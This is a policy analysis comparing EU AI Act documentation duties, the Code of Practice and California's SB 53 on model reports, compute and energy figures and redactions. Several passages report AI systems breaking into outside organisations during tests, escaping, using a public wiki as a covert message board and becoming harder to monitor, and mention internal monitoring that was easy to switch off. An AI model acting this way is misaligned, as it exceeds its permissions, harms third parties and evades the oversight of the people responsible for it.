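On security, the provider must name the types of attacker it intends to keep out. One type in the Code's glossary is roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, with no existing access to the company. The provider also describes all its defences and justifies any departure from the Code's list. OpenAI's card mentions some defences, such as encrypted checkpoints, but publishing the complete list would help someone trying to steal the model.

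Neither card has an equivalent to the last part of Measure 7.3, in which the provider describes in general terms the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including other AI models. The provider also describes how future models may differ and what new safeguards it plans. This is the clearest example on the list of information that companies would probably not publish voluntarily, because it would be valuable to competitors. The AI Office also receives the developer's full framework, which includes estimates of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far.

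Measure 7.4 requires the provider to give the regulator any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. The provider must also explain why it chose the evaluators or, if it used none, why the Code allowed that. The public already gets a fair amount of this from system cards and from evaluators such as METR, which published its own assessment of AI research at Anthropic.

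Measure 7.5 concerns discoveries that matter beyond the model. Samwald and colleagues give as examples a new scaling law (a regular relationship between performance and resources such as data or computing power), a much more efficient architecture, and methods that make it easier to spread training across many sites. They also list models whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow. OpenAI's card covers this last subject because the UK AI Security Institute examined it. Companies have a strong commercial reason not to publish the other discoveries.

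### Who receives each part of the documentation form

The Model Documentation Form records more ordinary technical facts, and it also applies to models without systemic risk. It marks each field for one or more of three recipients: the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers. These markings broadly follow the Act's two annexes, so the reasons for design choices, the fuller account of the training data, and the figures on computing power and energy are for the authorities only.

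The AI Office has to request the fields meant for it, and in the text that AGORA reproduces, it may ask only for elements necessary for its tasks. It can request fields on behalf of national authorities only when the information is "strictly necessary" for their supervision, as it might be when an authority assesses a recruitment tool that one company built on another company's model.

A provider must send the regulator a Model Report without being asked, but it could keep a completed form in its files for ten years without any official reading it. The same is true of the more detailed descriptions of architecture, evaluations and safeguards that Annex XI requires for models with systemic risk. Under Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter, the provider keeps these up to date and hands them over on request.

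The downstream fields are the hardest to justify keeping from the public. A developer with thousands of business customers can't count on all of them to keep the information secret, and if it will tell any start-up that builds on its model how many parameters the model has, it has little reason not to tell a researcher. The best counterargument is that customers, unlike the public, accept contractual limits on how they use the information. That may justify withholding some fields, but the Code does not require signatories to publish any of them and only encourages them to consider it.

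### When the public gets a summary

Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary describes the assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level, and the provider may remove sensitive security or commercial details. Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards already contain at least this much.

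The condition is difficult to apply. Publication might be necessary because outside researchers could find a mistake in the assessment, or because other companies need to know about a danger. But a provider could argue that once the AI Office has the full report, a public summary is rarely necessary. The measure doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary. In practice the provider will decide first, and the AI Office may object.

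A provider also owes the public no summary if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The Code sets three tests for this:

1. The provider doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
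3. The provider knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

A smaller, cheaper version of a flagship model would often pass. A new flagship usually wouldn't, since developers sell flagships on their higher scores.

The exemption is wider than it first appears. The reference model can be one that reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025, so the AI Office may never have received a Model Report on it. The Code also defines similarity separately for each risk, and Measure 10.2 doesn't specify whether a model must count as similar for every risk. The rule on six-monthly updates does require this. The provider must still send the AI Office a Model Report on an exempt model and justify the comparison in it, so the exemption affects the public much more than the regulator.

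California is stricter on this point. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish its four summaries for every new frontier model, whether or not anyone considers publication necessary. A card that meets SB 53's requirements will usually contain the descriptions that Measure 10.2 calls for, so the measure adds little for the biggest developers. The measure matters more for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which the EU presumes to pose systemic risk but SB 53 doesn't cover. The provider of such a model could decide that a summary was unnecessary and publish nothing about its risks, without clearly breaking either set of rules.

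### The information requests of August 2026

The AI Office's first formal requests partly show how it uses its right to information. Mätzler dates them to 24 August 2026. Most later dates in the press refer to public confirmation. Virkkunen told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Borak reported the same day in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) that a spokesman had also confirmed the requests.

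The Commission then announced the requests on 1 September, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP story in The Star. The story also reports that Virkkunen had posted about them on LinkedIn the weekend before. That post may be why the news site Forkast gives the date of issue as Saturday, 29 August.

The sources also differ on which companies the figure of "more than 30" covers. Borak and The Star use it for all recipients, which Borak places in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv uses it for companies that received questions about copyright, and does not say how many leading developers received questions about safety. Both could be right. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties, which suggests a smaller group within the full set of recipients.

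Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people or an AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use after release. Much of this belongs in a Model Report, so the office would have had less reason to ask if it already had thorough reports from every company it questioned.

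The choice of recipients may explain the overlap. Virkkunen said that not every provider received a request, because the office had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites a report by the news agency Agence Europe that the requests went mainly to companies outside such informal exchanges. The Commission has not named the recipients. Forkast lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Cornelißen notes that the Commission would not confirm whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. The August requests probably went largely to the companies the office knew least about, where a legal power should matter most according to the obligation view.

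Mätzler concludes that providers should have prepared by now. The office expects them to have worked out whether their models pose systemic risk, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. He considers the title of the requests, "Simple request for information", misleading. Cornelißen points out that the Commission can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading reply as well as for breaking the underlying rules.

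dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in a separate round of requests that month, after several cyberattacks by out-of-control AI systems. During tests, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations.

According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, the AI Office acted after judging the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient. The account is second-hand, but it supports the obligation view quite directly, because officials wanted more than the companies had volunteered and had the power to demand it. However, the account concerns incidents and doesn't show that the companies' system cards were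 inadequate as release documents.

By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Measure 7.5 includes reasoning that people find harder to follow among its examples, so either the Model Reports hadn't covered the subject or the office wanted more than they contained. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing their replies.

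The office's powers may not cover these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to them. The Act exempts research, and the models were being tested when they escaped. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act does not apply, the EU's right to information is weakest before release, when the public also knows least about a model. California's confidential summaries of risk from internal use cover that period.

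### Candour and outside checking

Supporters of confidential filing argue that companies will tell a regulator things they would never publish. The six-month plans and the full account of security measures fit that argument well. Samwald and colleagues also note two legal protections for providers: the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what they submit, and reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

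The AI Office can fine the companies whose Model Reports it reads, so a company's lawyers will probably check a Model Report at least as carefully as a system card. Because the reports are confidential, companies don't have to worry about how competitors and journalists will use them, but they still have to worry about the regulator. I therefore expect Model Reports to be more complete than system cards, but not necessarily more candid.

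Confidentiality also means far fewer people can find mistakes. When a developer publishes a system card, academics, rival laboratories and reviewers such as Mowshowitz can point out a badly designed test. Only the AI Office and the experts it consults can do that for a Model Report. The reports also can't create the competition over safety that Bommasani and colleagues hoped for, because customers and investors can't read and compare them.

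On 5 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Cornelißen writes that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. The public can't tell whether this episode counted as such a breach or, if it did, whether OpenAI met the deadline.

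The AI Office could answer some questions of this kind without releasing the reports themselves, by publishing how many Model Reports and incident reports it had received, how many were late, and how often it had sent one back for more work. Those figures would reveal no company's secrets, and they would help outsiders judge the developers as a group and the office itself.

The Code provides another partial remedy. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the models' written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt. Evaluators who follow the company's disclosure procedure can publish what they find, and the company can't delay them by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. If companies comply, outsiders could run many of the kinds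 of tests a Model Report relies on without seeing the report. SB 53 has no comparable requirement.

Without such checks, the value of the confidential documents depends on the officials who read them. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's chairs expected at most 15 providers to have systemic-risk models. With 15 providers, the office would have fewer than three safety staff for each, and these staff have other work besides reading reports. A provider may also release several models a year.

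The office has some help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the work of its lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, on the safety, verification and control of AI-enabled systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can also test models directly. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

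Direct testing matters because a Model Report is still the company's own account. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, make this criticism of the EU rules in general in an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims, including those about evaluation results. Even the random samples are drawn by the provider, so an official who doubted that they were random would have to request a larger set or rerun the evaluation.

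It is uncertain how often the office will go that far. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the office's choices in the first months of enforcement will determine whether providers treat the Code as a serious framework or "a voluntary gesture". The European Commission describes technical compliance dialogues as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Dialogue may well get answers faster than a formal demand, especially from companies that want to cooperate. But it takes place in private, so a developer could correct a serious weakness in its Model Report after meeting with officials without the public learning about the weakness or that the oversight had worked.

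## Training compute and energy figures

The confidential file for the AI Office includes figures for the computing power (compute) and electricity used to train a model, which leading developers' system cards now usually leave out. A few developers used to publish such figures voluntarily, but some had stopped by late 2025. The EU rules therefore give the regulator new information, while the public mostly still has to rely on estimates.

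### What the provider has to record

Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires documentation of training compute, training time and energy use. A provider that doesn't know the energy figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. The annex doesn't set units or a level of precision. For companies that follow the Code of Practice, the *Model Documentation Form* specifies both, and the amount of detail provided depends on the reader.

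| Figure | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Operations used in training | At least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 | Order of magnitude only | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
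| Operations used to run the model on a sample task | At least two significant figures | The same | Nothing |

A chip-day is one chip running for one day. For compute and energy, the provider must also explain how it measured or estimated the figure.

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud company, which may not tell them how much power its data centres draw. If a provider can't estimate the training energy because a hardware or compute supplier withholds critical information, it may write "N/A", but it must state what type of information it lacks. This exception should be rare, because a provider that can report its chip-days, as the form requires, can get a reasonable estimate by multiplying them by a typical power draw per chip.

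The form leaves out the electricity a model consumes once people are using it. The last row of the table is the closest entry, but it covers computing operations, not energy, for a task the provider chooses, such as generating 100,000 tokens.

SB 53 sets its threshold by training compute but doesn't require developers to publish how much they used, or any energy figure. The existence of a system card doesn't show whether a model exceeds the threshold, because companies also publish cards for smaller models.

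### Estimating compute from hardware or architecture

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods of estimating training compute. Providers may use either of these or another method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent.

The hardware method starts with the chips. The provider multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), the most operations each could theoretically perform per second (H), and the average share of that maximum they achieved (U):

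C = N × L × H × U

Utilisation matters because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts typical utilisation at 30 to 50 percent for large runs. A chip's theoretical maximum speed depends on the number format. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

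The architecture method starts with the model. For some large language models, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (P) multiplied by the number of training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train a model on one token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the model to adjust the parameters takes about four more. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

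The formula assumes that every parameter is active for every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters at a time, and for these Epoch AI counts only the active ones. The June 2026 card for Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA, 2026) lists 550 billion parameters in total but 55 billion active, so using the total would overestimate the compute tenfold.

To check whether a model poses systemic risk, the Commission wants providers to count, as a general rule, all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including any later training before release. If a provider generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and exploratory research. In distillation, where a larger "parent" model's outputs are used to train a new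 model, the provider can also leave out the compute used to train the parent. A small model can therefore have a modest official figure even though it depends on a parent that took a lot of compute to train.

The AI Office is well placed to check the numbers, because the form also gives it the parameter count and the amount of training data to two significant figures. It can run both methods and ask questions if the results differ. But it would have to allow for repeated data. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens in all, so an estimate based only on the size of the data set would be far too low. *Training compute thresholds*, an external study for the Commission, also says that compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures and that standard methods are needed.

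### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, and average utilisation is 40 percent. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

20,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

That is about six times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and a little under two-thirds of California's threshold for a frontier model. A 30 percent error in either direction gives a range of 4.4 × 10^25 to 8.1 × 10^25, which wouldn't change the model's status under either law. If training continued on the same chips, the model would pass California's threshold after about 145 days.

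Epoch AI estimates peak power by multiplying a chip's rated power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 to include cooling and other data centre overheads. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used training chip, is rated at 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts with these additions. The 20,000 chips would draw 28 megawatts and use about 60,000 megawatt-hours over 2,160 hours. This energy figure is probably somewhat high because it assumes peak power throughout.

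On the form, the developer would enter 90 days, about 2 million chip-days, 6.2 × 10^25 operations and 6.0 × 10^4 megawatt-hours. A national authority would see the full energy figure but only the order of magnitude of the operations. An official with a rough idea of the hardware could use the energy figure to estimate the compute much more closely, so withholding the exact number of operations does little to conceal it.

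The law firm White & Case notes in *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* that energy consumption is one of the factors that can lead to a model being classified as posing systemic risk.

### What developers used to publish

Meta disclosed the most among the large developers. Its July 2024 card for Llama 3.1 reported 30.84 million H100 chip-hours for the largest version and estimated emissions of 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. At 40 percent utilisation, the hardware method gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The architecture method gives at least 3.6 × 10^25, since Meta also disclosed the model's 405 billion parameters and more than 15 trillion training tokens. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 in a separate paper. Meta's voluntary disclosures were enough for a reader to do much of the AI Office's checking in 2024.

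In its guidelines, the European Commission estimated the training compute of two unnamed models from the chip-hours reported on their model cards. It used such estimates to help set its threshold for what counts as a general-purpose model.

Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 still reported 7.38 million chip-hours and 1,999 tonnes of emissions for two models. But Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), a summary of that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

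Mistral's July 2025 life-cycle study of Mistral Large 2 estimated that training and 18 months of use produced 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. It also covered the materials used to make the hardware, which Annex XI doesn't mention. Yet the index put Mistral among the companies that disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index assessed a different model, Mistral Medium 3, which may explain the rating. Mistral didn't make such studies a regular part of its releases.

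In August 2025, Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity. This is the company's best-known energy figure, and it covers use rather than training. Counting only active chips gave 0.10 watt-hours, which Google said substantially underestimated the real footprint. The accompanying paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), reported that emissions for the median prompt had fallen 44-fold in a year.

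This is useful information that the EU form doesn't cover, but it doesn't show how much energy Google used to train Gemini or how much all the prompts use together. At 0.24 watt-hours each, it would take about 250 billion prompts to match the training run in the worked example, and a service handling a billion a day would reach that number in just over eight months. A median can also hide how much energy the most demanding tasks use. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) describes wide variation between models, tasks and hardware, and calls for developers to provide task-specific figures that outsiders can verify.

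AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had the clearest decline in disclosure. Wan and colleagues record that it disclosed training compute of 6 × 10^23 operations and energy use of between 570 and 760 megawatt-hours in 2024, but neither figure in 2025. The 2024 figures provide a check on the arithmetic above. At the worked example's ratio of energy to compute, a run of that size would use about 580 megawatt-hours, which is within the company's range.

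AI21 Labs published its numbers in 2024, when scores on the index briefly improved and several other companies also revealed their compute and hardware for the first time. A year later, ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, disclosed no energy, carbon or water figures. The exceptions were IBM, Meta and Writer.

The index has nine indicators on compute, and the EU form covers roughly four of them: the number of operations, duration, hardware and energy use of the final training run. It doesn't cover carbon emissions, water use, compute used for research, the company that supplied the compute, or how the developer divided its compute among teams.

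### The cards of 2025 and 2026

The training section of Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 doesn't give the number of operations, the hardware or the energy used, and nothing in the card's table of contents suggests that they appear elsewhere. All the training figures in the worked example would fit on one line, so a lack of space can't explain the omission.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) has a section called "Implementation and Sustainability", but the section gives no figure for training compute or energy. It says that Google's own TPU chips can train models considerably faster than ordinary processors, a claim that would apply to almost any model Google trains. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) says it contains more essential information than earlier cards. It lists additions on the training data set,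 distribution and intended uses, but none on compute or energy. The EU's documentation also covers the three added subjects.

Google has continued to publish efficiency figures. In April, Huang and Patterson (2026), both at Google, reported that the company's latest chip was about 3.7 times better than an earlier one on a measure of lifetime emissions per unit of computing. Like the figure for a single prompt, this measures how efficiently Google computes but not how much computing a particular model needed.

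NVIDIA's card for Nemotron 3 Ultra is more useful for making estimates because it gives the total and active parameter counts, the number formats, and the project dates, December 2025 to April 2026. NVIDIA sells the hardware and wants other companies to train models of this kind, so it has less reason than most developers to hide how it made its own.

On this evidence, the codification view doesn't hold for compute and energy. Leading developers surely know roughly how much compute they used, if only because they pay for it, but they weren't routinely publishing the number. It is harder to tell from outside whether the law also led companies to start measuring their energy use. Tech companies already track electricity in their data centres, but a start-up that rents chips may have had to make its first estimate to complete the form.

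### Estimates from outside

When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI uses whatever details it can find. It prefers to count operations from the architecture, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. If it can't use either method, it can compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This assumes that the developer is about as efficient as the others, although efficiency is one of the things people want to learn about.

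Epoch AI grades its training compute estimates by how far they might be from the true value, at 90 percent confidence. The table applies Epoch's three grades to the model in the worked example, supposing that outsiders had estimated its training compute at 6.2 × 10^25 operations.

| Grade | Error | Range for the example | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3 times | 2.1 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 | Yes | Unclear |
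| Likely | Up to 10 times | 6.2 × 10^24 to 6.2 × 10^26 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Speculative | Up to 31 times | 2.0 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^27 | Unclear | Unclear |

Epoch AI gives its GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one, since it had only second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. Even an estimate with Epoch's best grade wouldn't show whether the model in the example was a frontier model under California law, but the provider's own figure would, because its error is no more than 30 percent.

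These estimates are more useful for trends. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run it lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Later models may have used more, but developers haven't published figures for many of them.

Epoch AI has also begun to estimate compute for whole companies. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers the compute that five top developers use for research, training and serving customers. In an earlier piece, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI warned that such figures were more tentative than its standard work. The figures can help people understand the industry's demand for chips and power, but they don't show how much compute went into a particular model.

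### Strategy and the public interest

The best argument for keeping training compute secret is that it reveals how good a developer's methods are. If two models perform equally well and one needed a third of the compute, the developer of the other model learns that a much better method exists and is worth looking for. Readers can also use the compute figure to estimate cost. The 43 million chip-hours in the worked example would cost about $86 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

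The EU figure would show competitors only part of the compute a developer uses for research. It excludes most of the experiments that companies run before they commit to a long training run, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that leading companies use a lot of compute on these experiments. Disclosure would still be valuable to rivals, as it is to the public, because outside estimates of the figure have wide error ranges.

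The energy-planning half of the public-interest argument is weaker than it looks. Demand is certainly growing. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, cites estimates that data centres accounted for up to 1.5 percent of global electricity demand in 2024 and that their demand will double by 2030. Stanford adds that investment in data centres has strained the grid and contributed to higher energy prices. But a grid operator needs to know where a data centre is, when it will open and how much power it will draw at its peak. An energy total for a model that has already been trained, possibly at several sites, provides none of this information. Reporting by data centres, which EU energy law already requires in some cases, is more useful for energy planning.

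Energy figures for each model would be more useful to customers comparing products and to researchers studying whether training is becoming more efficient. Even companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines can't recover the training figures. *VERA* (2026), which presents a tool for checking such models against the EU rules, measures the electricity its own tests use but notes that a company using the model may be unable to observe the training compute or energy directly.

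The argument about coverage is stronger, because compute determines which companies have the heaviest duties in both places, and developers calculate it themselves. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets or will meet the systemic-risk threshold, so the notice may be due before training has finished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run. Journalists and researchers could spot some implausible claims, but only if they could see the figures.

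There will soon be many more models to check. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would be trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10^26. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 by 2030.

As a compromise, developers could publish only the order of magnitude of their training compute, rounded down. Because both coverage thresholds are powers of ten, anyone could then see whether a model was above 10^25 or 10^26. The form already has a field for this figure, which goes to national authorities. Competitors would learn very little about efficiency, since the model in the worked example and one trained with half as much compute would both appear as 10^25. A developer could still understate its compute to stay just below a threshold, but the resulting figure would be public.

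### Steps towards publication

The European Commission requested standards on energy and resource efficiency, but according to the Bundesnetzagentur they haven't been delivered, so the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined. Until the Commission adopts a common measurement method, each provider describes its own. Two companies could therefore report different energy totals for similar training runs because only one included cooling.

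According to White & Case, the Commission has been exploring an energy and emissions label for AI. It must also report on progress with the energy standards, first by August 2028, and can recommend binding measures.

*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes going further. It would require developers to disclose the energy used in the main training run of any model above 10^23 operations, and services that handle more than 10 million queries a day to report their energy use and carbon emissions quarterly. The paper correctly argues that developers can calculate training energy from their logs without revealing a model's architecture. But energy and compute are closely linked, as the AI21 Labs figures show, so developers who want to keep their compute secret would probably object to publishing their training energy too.

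Public buyers could get some of the information sooner, because a government that made the figures a condition of a contract would have more leverage than a researcher who asked for them. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, documents each model with the compute and energy fields from the EU form, including the option to enter "N/A".

The AI Office could also publish aggregates. A total for all systemic-risk models might reveal individual companies' figures, because few companies make these models and each could subtract its own share. A count of models in each power-of-ten range would carry less risk, and the office could compile it from the forms as soon as it had requested them.

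## Redaction of trade secrets and security details

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts part of a published document must say so and, as far as it safely can, explain why. The duty probably doesn't cover details the developer never wrote into the document, which is a large gap because the safety part of a transparency report consists of summaries. In Europe, the AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, but developers can omit details from the public summary without marking the omissions.

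### What each set of rules allows

A company that publishes a voluntary card can omit whatever it likes without saying so. Mitchell and colleagues accepted such omissions for training data and proprietary techniques when they proposed the model card.

SB 53's redaction clause, in the text AGORA reproduces, covers both frontier AI frameworks and transparency reports. A redaction must be "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version and keep the redacted information for five years. For example, a developer that removed the name of a virus from a test result could write "name of virus removed for public safety". The developer may write less if even that description would reveal the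 secret.

Under the EU Code of Practice, only national security law can justify redacting the AI Office's copy of the Model Report. Samwald and colleagues include any national security law that binds the provider, which could be an American one. A provider can't withhold a training method from the office just because it is valuable.

EU law restricts what officials can do with the information that providers give them. Article 53(7) of the AI Act applies the confidentiality rules of Article 78 to documentation that the AI Office obtains from providers, including trade secrets. Those rules require the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the Act to protect intellectual property, business secrets such as source code, and security interests. They also cover Model Reports.

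The Code lets a provider leave "sensitive commercial information" out of the public summary of a Model Report. This exception is probably broader than California's exception for "trade secrets", and the Code doesn't require the provider to mark or explain what it removed from the summary.

| Document | What the developer may withhold | Must it mark the gap? | Who holds the full text? |
|---|---|---|---|
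| Voluntary card | Anything | No | The developer, if it keeps one |
| Framework or transparency report (SB 53) | What the listed grounds make it necessary to withhold | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The developer, for five years |
| Model Report, AI Office's copy | Only what national security law requires | The Code doesn't specify | The developer and, apart from any such redactions, the AI Office |
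| Model Report, public summary | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | No | The developer and the AI Office |

### Redacting and omitting

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help a novice with ten steps in growing a dangerous virus, and the model helps with seven. One public summary might read, "The model helped with seven of ten steps. We have removed the list of steps for public safety." Another might read, "The model gave novices meaningful help with some laboratory work." An attacker couldn't learn from either summary which steps the model can help with, but only readers of the first would know that a list exists and why it is missing.

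Whether the second summary complies with SB 53 depends on what counts as redacting, and the statute defines neither "redact" nor "summary". On a narrow reading, the developer redacted nothing. The duties to explain redactions and keep the full text apply when a developer "redacts information in a document". Here the document is the summary, and nobody removed any text from it. It leaves information out, as any summary does.

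On a broader reading, the duties also apply when a developer leaves something out of a summary because it is secret. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the clause by wording the summary so that it needs no redactions. The list of permitted grounds and the requirement that a redaction be necessary would then restrict only developers that visibly redacted text.

The narrow reading fits the wording better and is easier to apply. Under the broader one, a developer would have to decide, for each of perhaps thousands of missing details, whether it had omitted the detail for brevity or secrecy. The clause would still apply to frameworks under the narrow reading. A large developer must publish the framework it actually follows, not a summary of it, so removing a passage from the public copy is plainly a redaction.

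Even on the narrow reading, a developer has to summarise the results of its risk assessments, and a summary that left out the only alarming result would hardly do that. It might also break SB 53's separate ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer therefore has much more freedom to silently omit details than conclusions.

If leaving out the seven steps doesn't count as a redaction, the redaction clause doesn't require the developer to keep the list, so an official who asks for it three years later may find that it no longer exists.

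The attorney general or a court could settle whether withholding a result from a summary counts as redacting it. The law firm ZwillGen doesn't discuss this question in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), but it advises companies not to redact so much that their disclosures lose their value. It expects legal teams to work out which parts of protocols and test results they can safely withhold.

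A cautious developer could satisfy both readings by adding a short list of the kinds of material it left out. Lucas Sato of METR wrote such a list in a forum comment on a METR report that OpenAI had reviewed before publication. The omitted material included details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from a model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato added that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions. Readers can't verify that themselves, but they know what kinds of material to ask about.

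### Marked redactions in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports, which are separate from its system cards, contain the clearest examples of marked redactions. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and each covers the company's models and safeguards together.

Anthropic was marking redactions before SB 53 took effect. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it told readers that it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that was too commercially sensitive for the public benefit to justify publishing it. Anthropic showed the full version to METR, which found the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025). This supports the codification view for at least one company, although METR's review came out in October 2025, a month after the governor signed the law.

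The practice continued in 2026. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", just before the appendix on protecting model weights. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave much the same two reasons for removing text as in the pilot, and promised that internal and external reviewers would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

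According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page August report, Anthropic listed ten controls that protect its model weights, such as requiring two people to approve access. It redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. It also disclosed weaknesses in its system for monitoring its models' work inside the company, including simple ways to turn the monitoring off, but described them only in the unredacted version.

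SB 53's redaction clause may not apply to any of these reports, because it covers documents that a developer publishes to comply with the statute's publication rules. In February, Anthropic wrote that its risk report might serve some regulatory requirements but wasn't designed to meet them all, and that it addressed SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents.

Since July 2026, Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy has required it to disclose the existence of each redaction in a public risk report and to aim to give a brief justification. Anthropic noted that its previous report already met this standard. The permitted reasons resemble California's and also include personal privacy, but the list is open-ended. Anthropic warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

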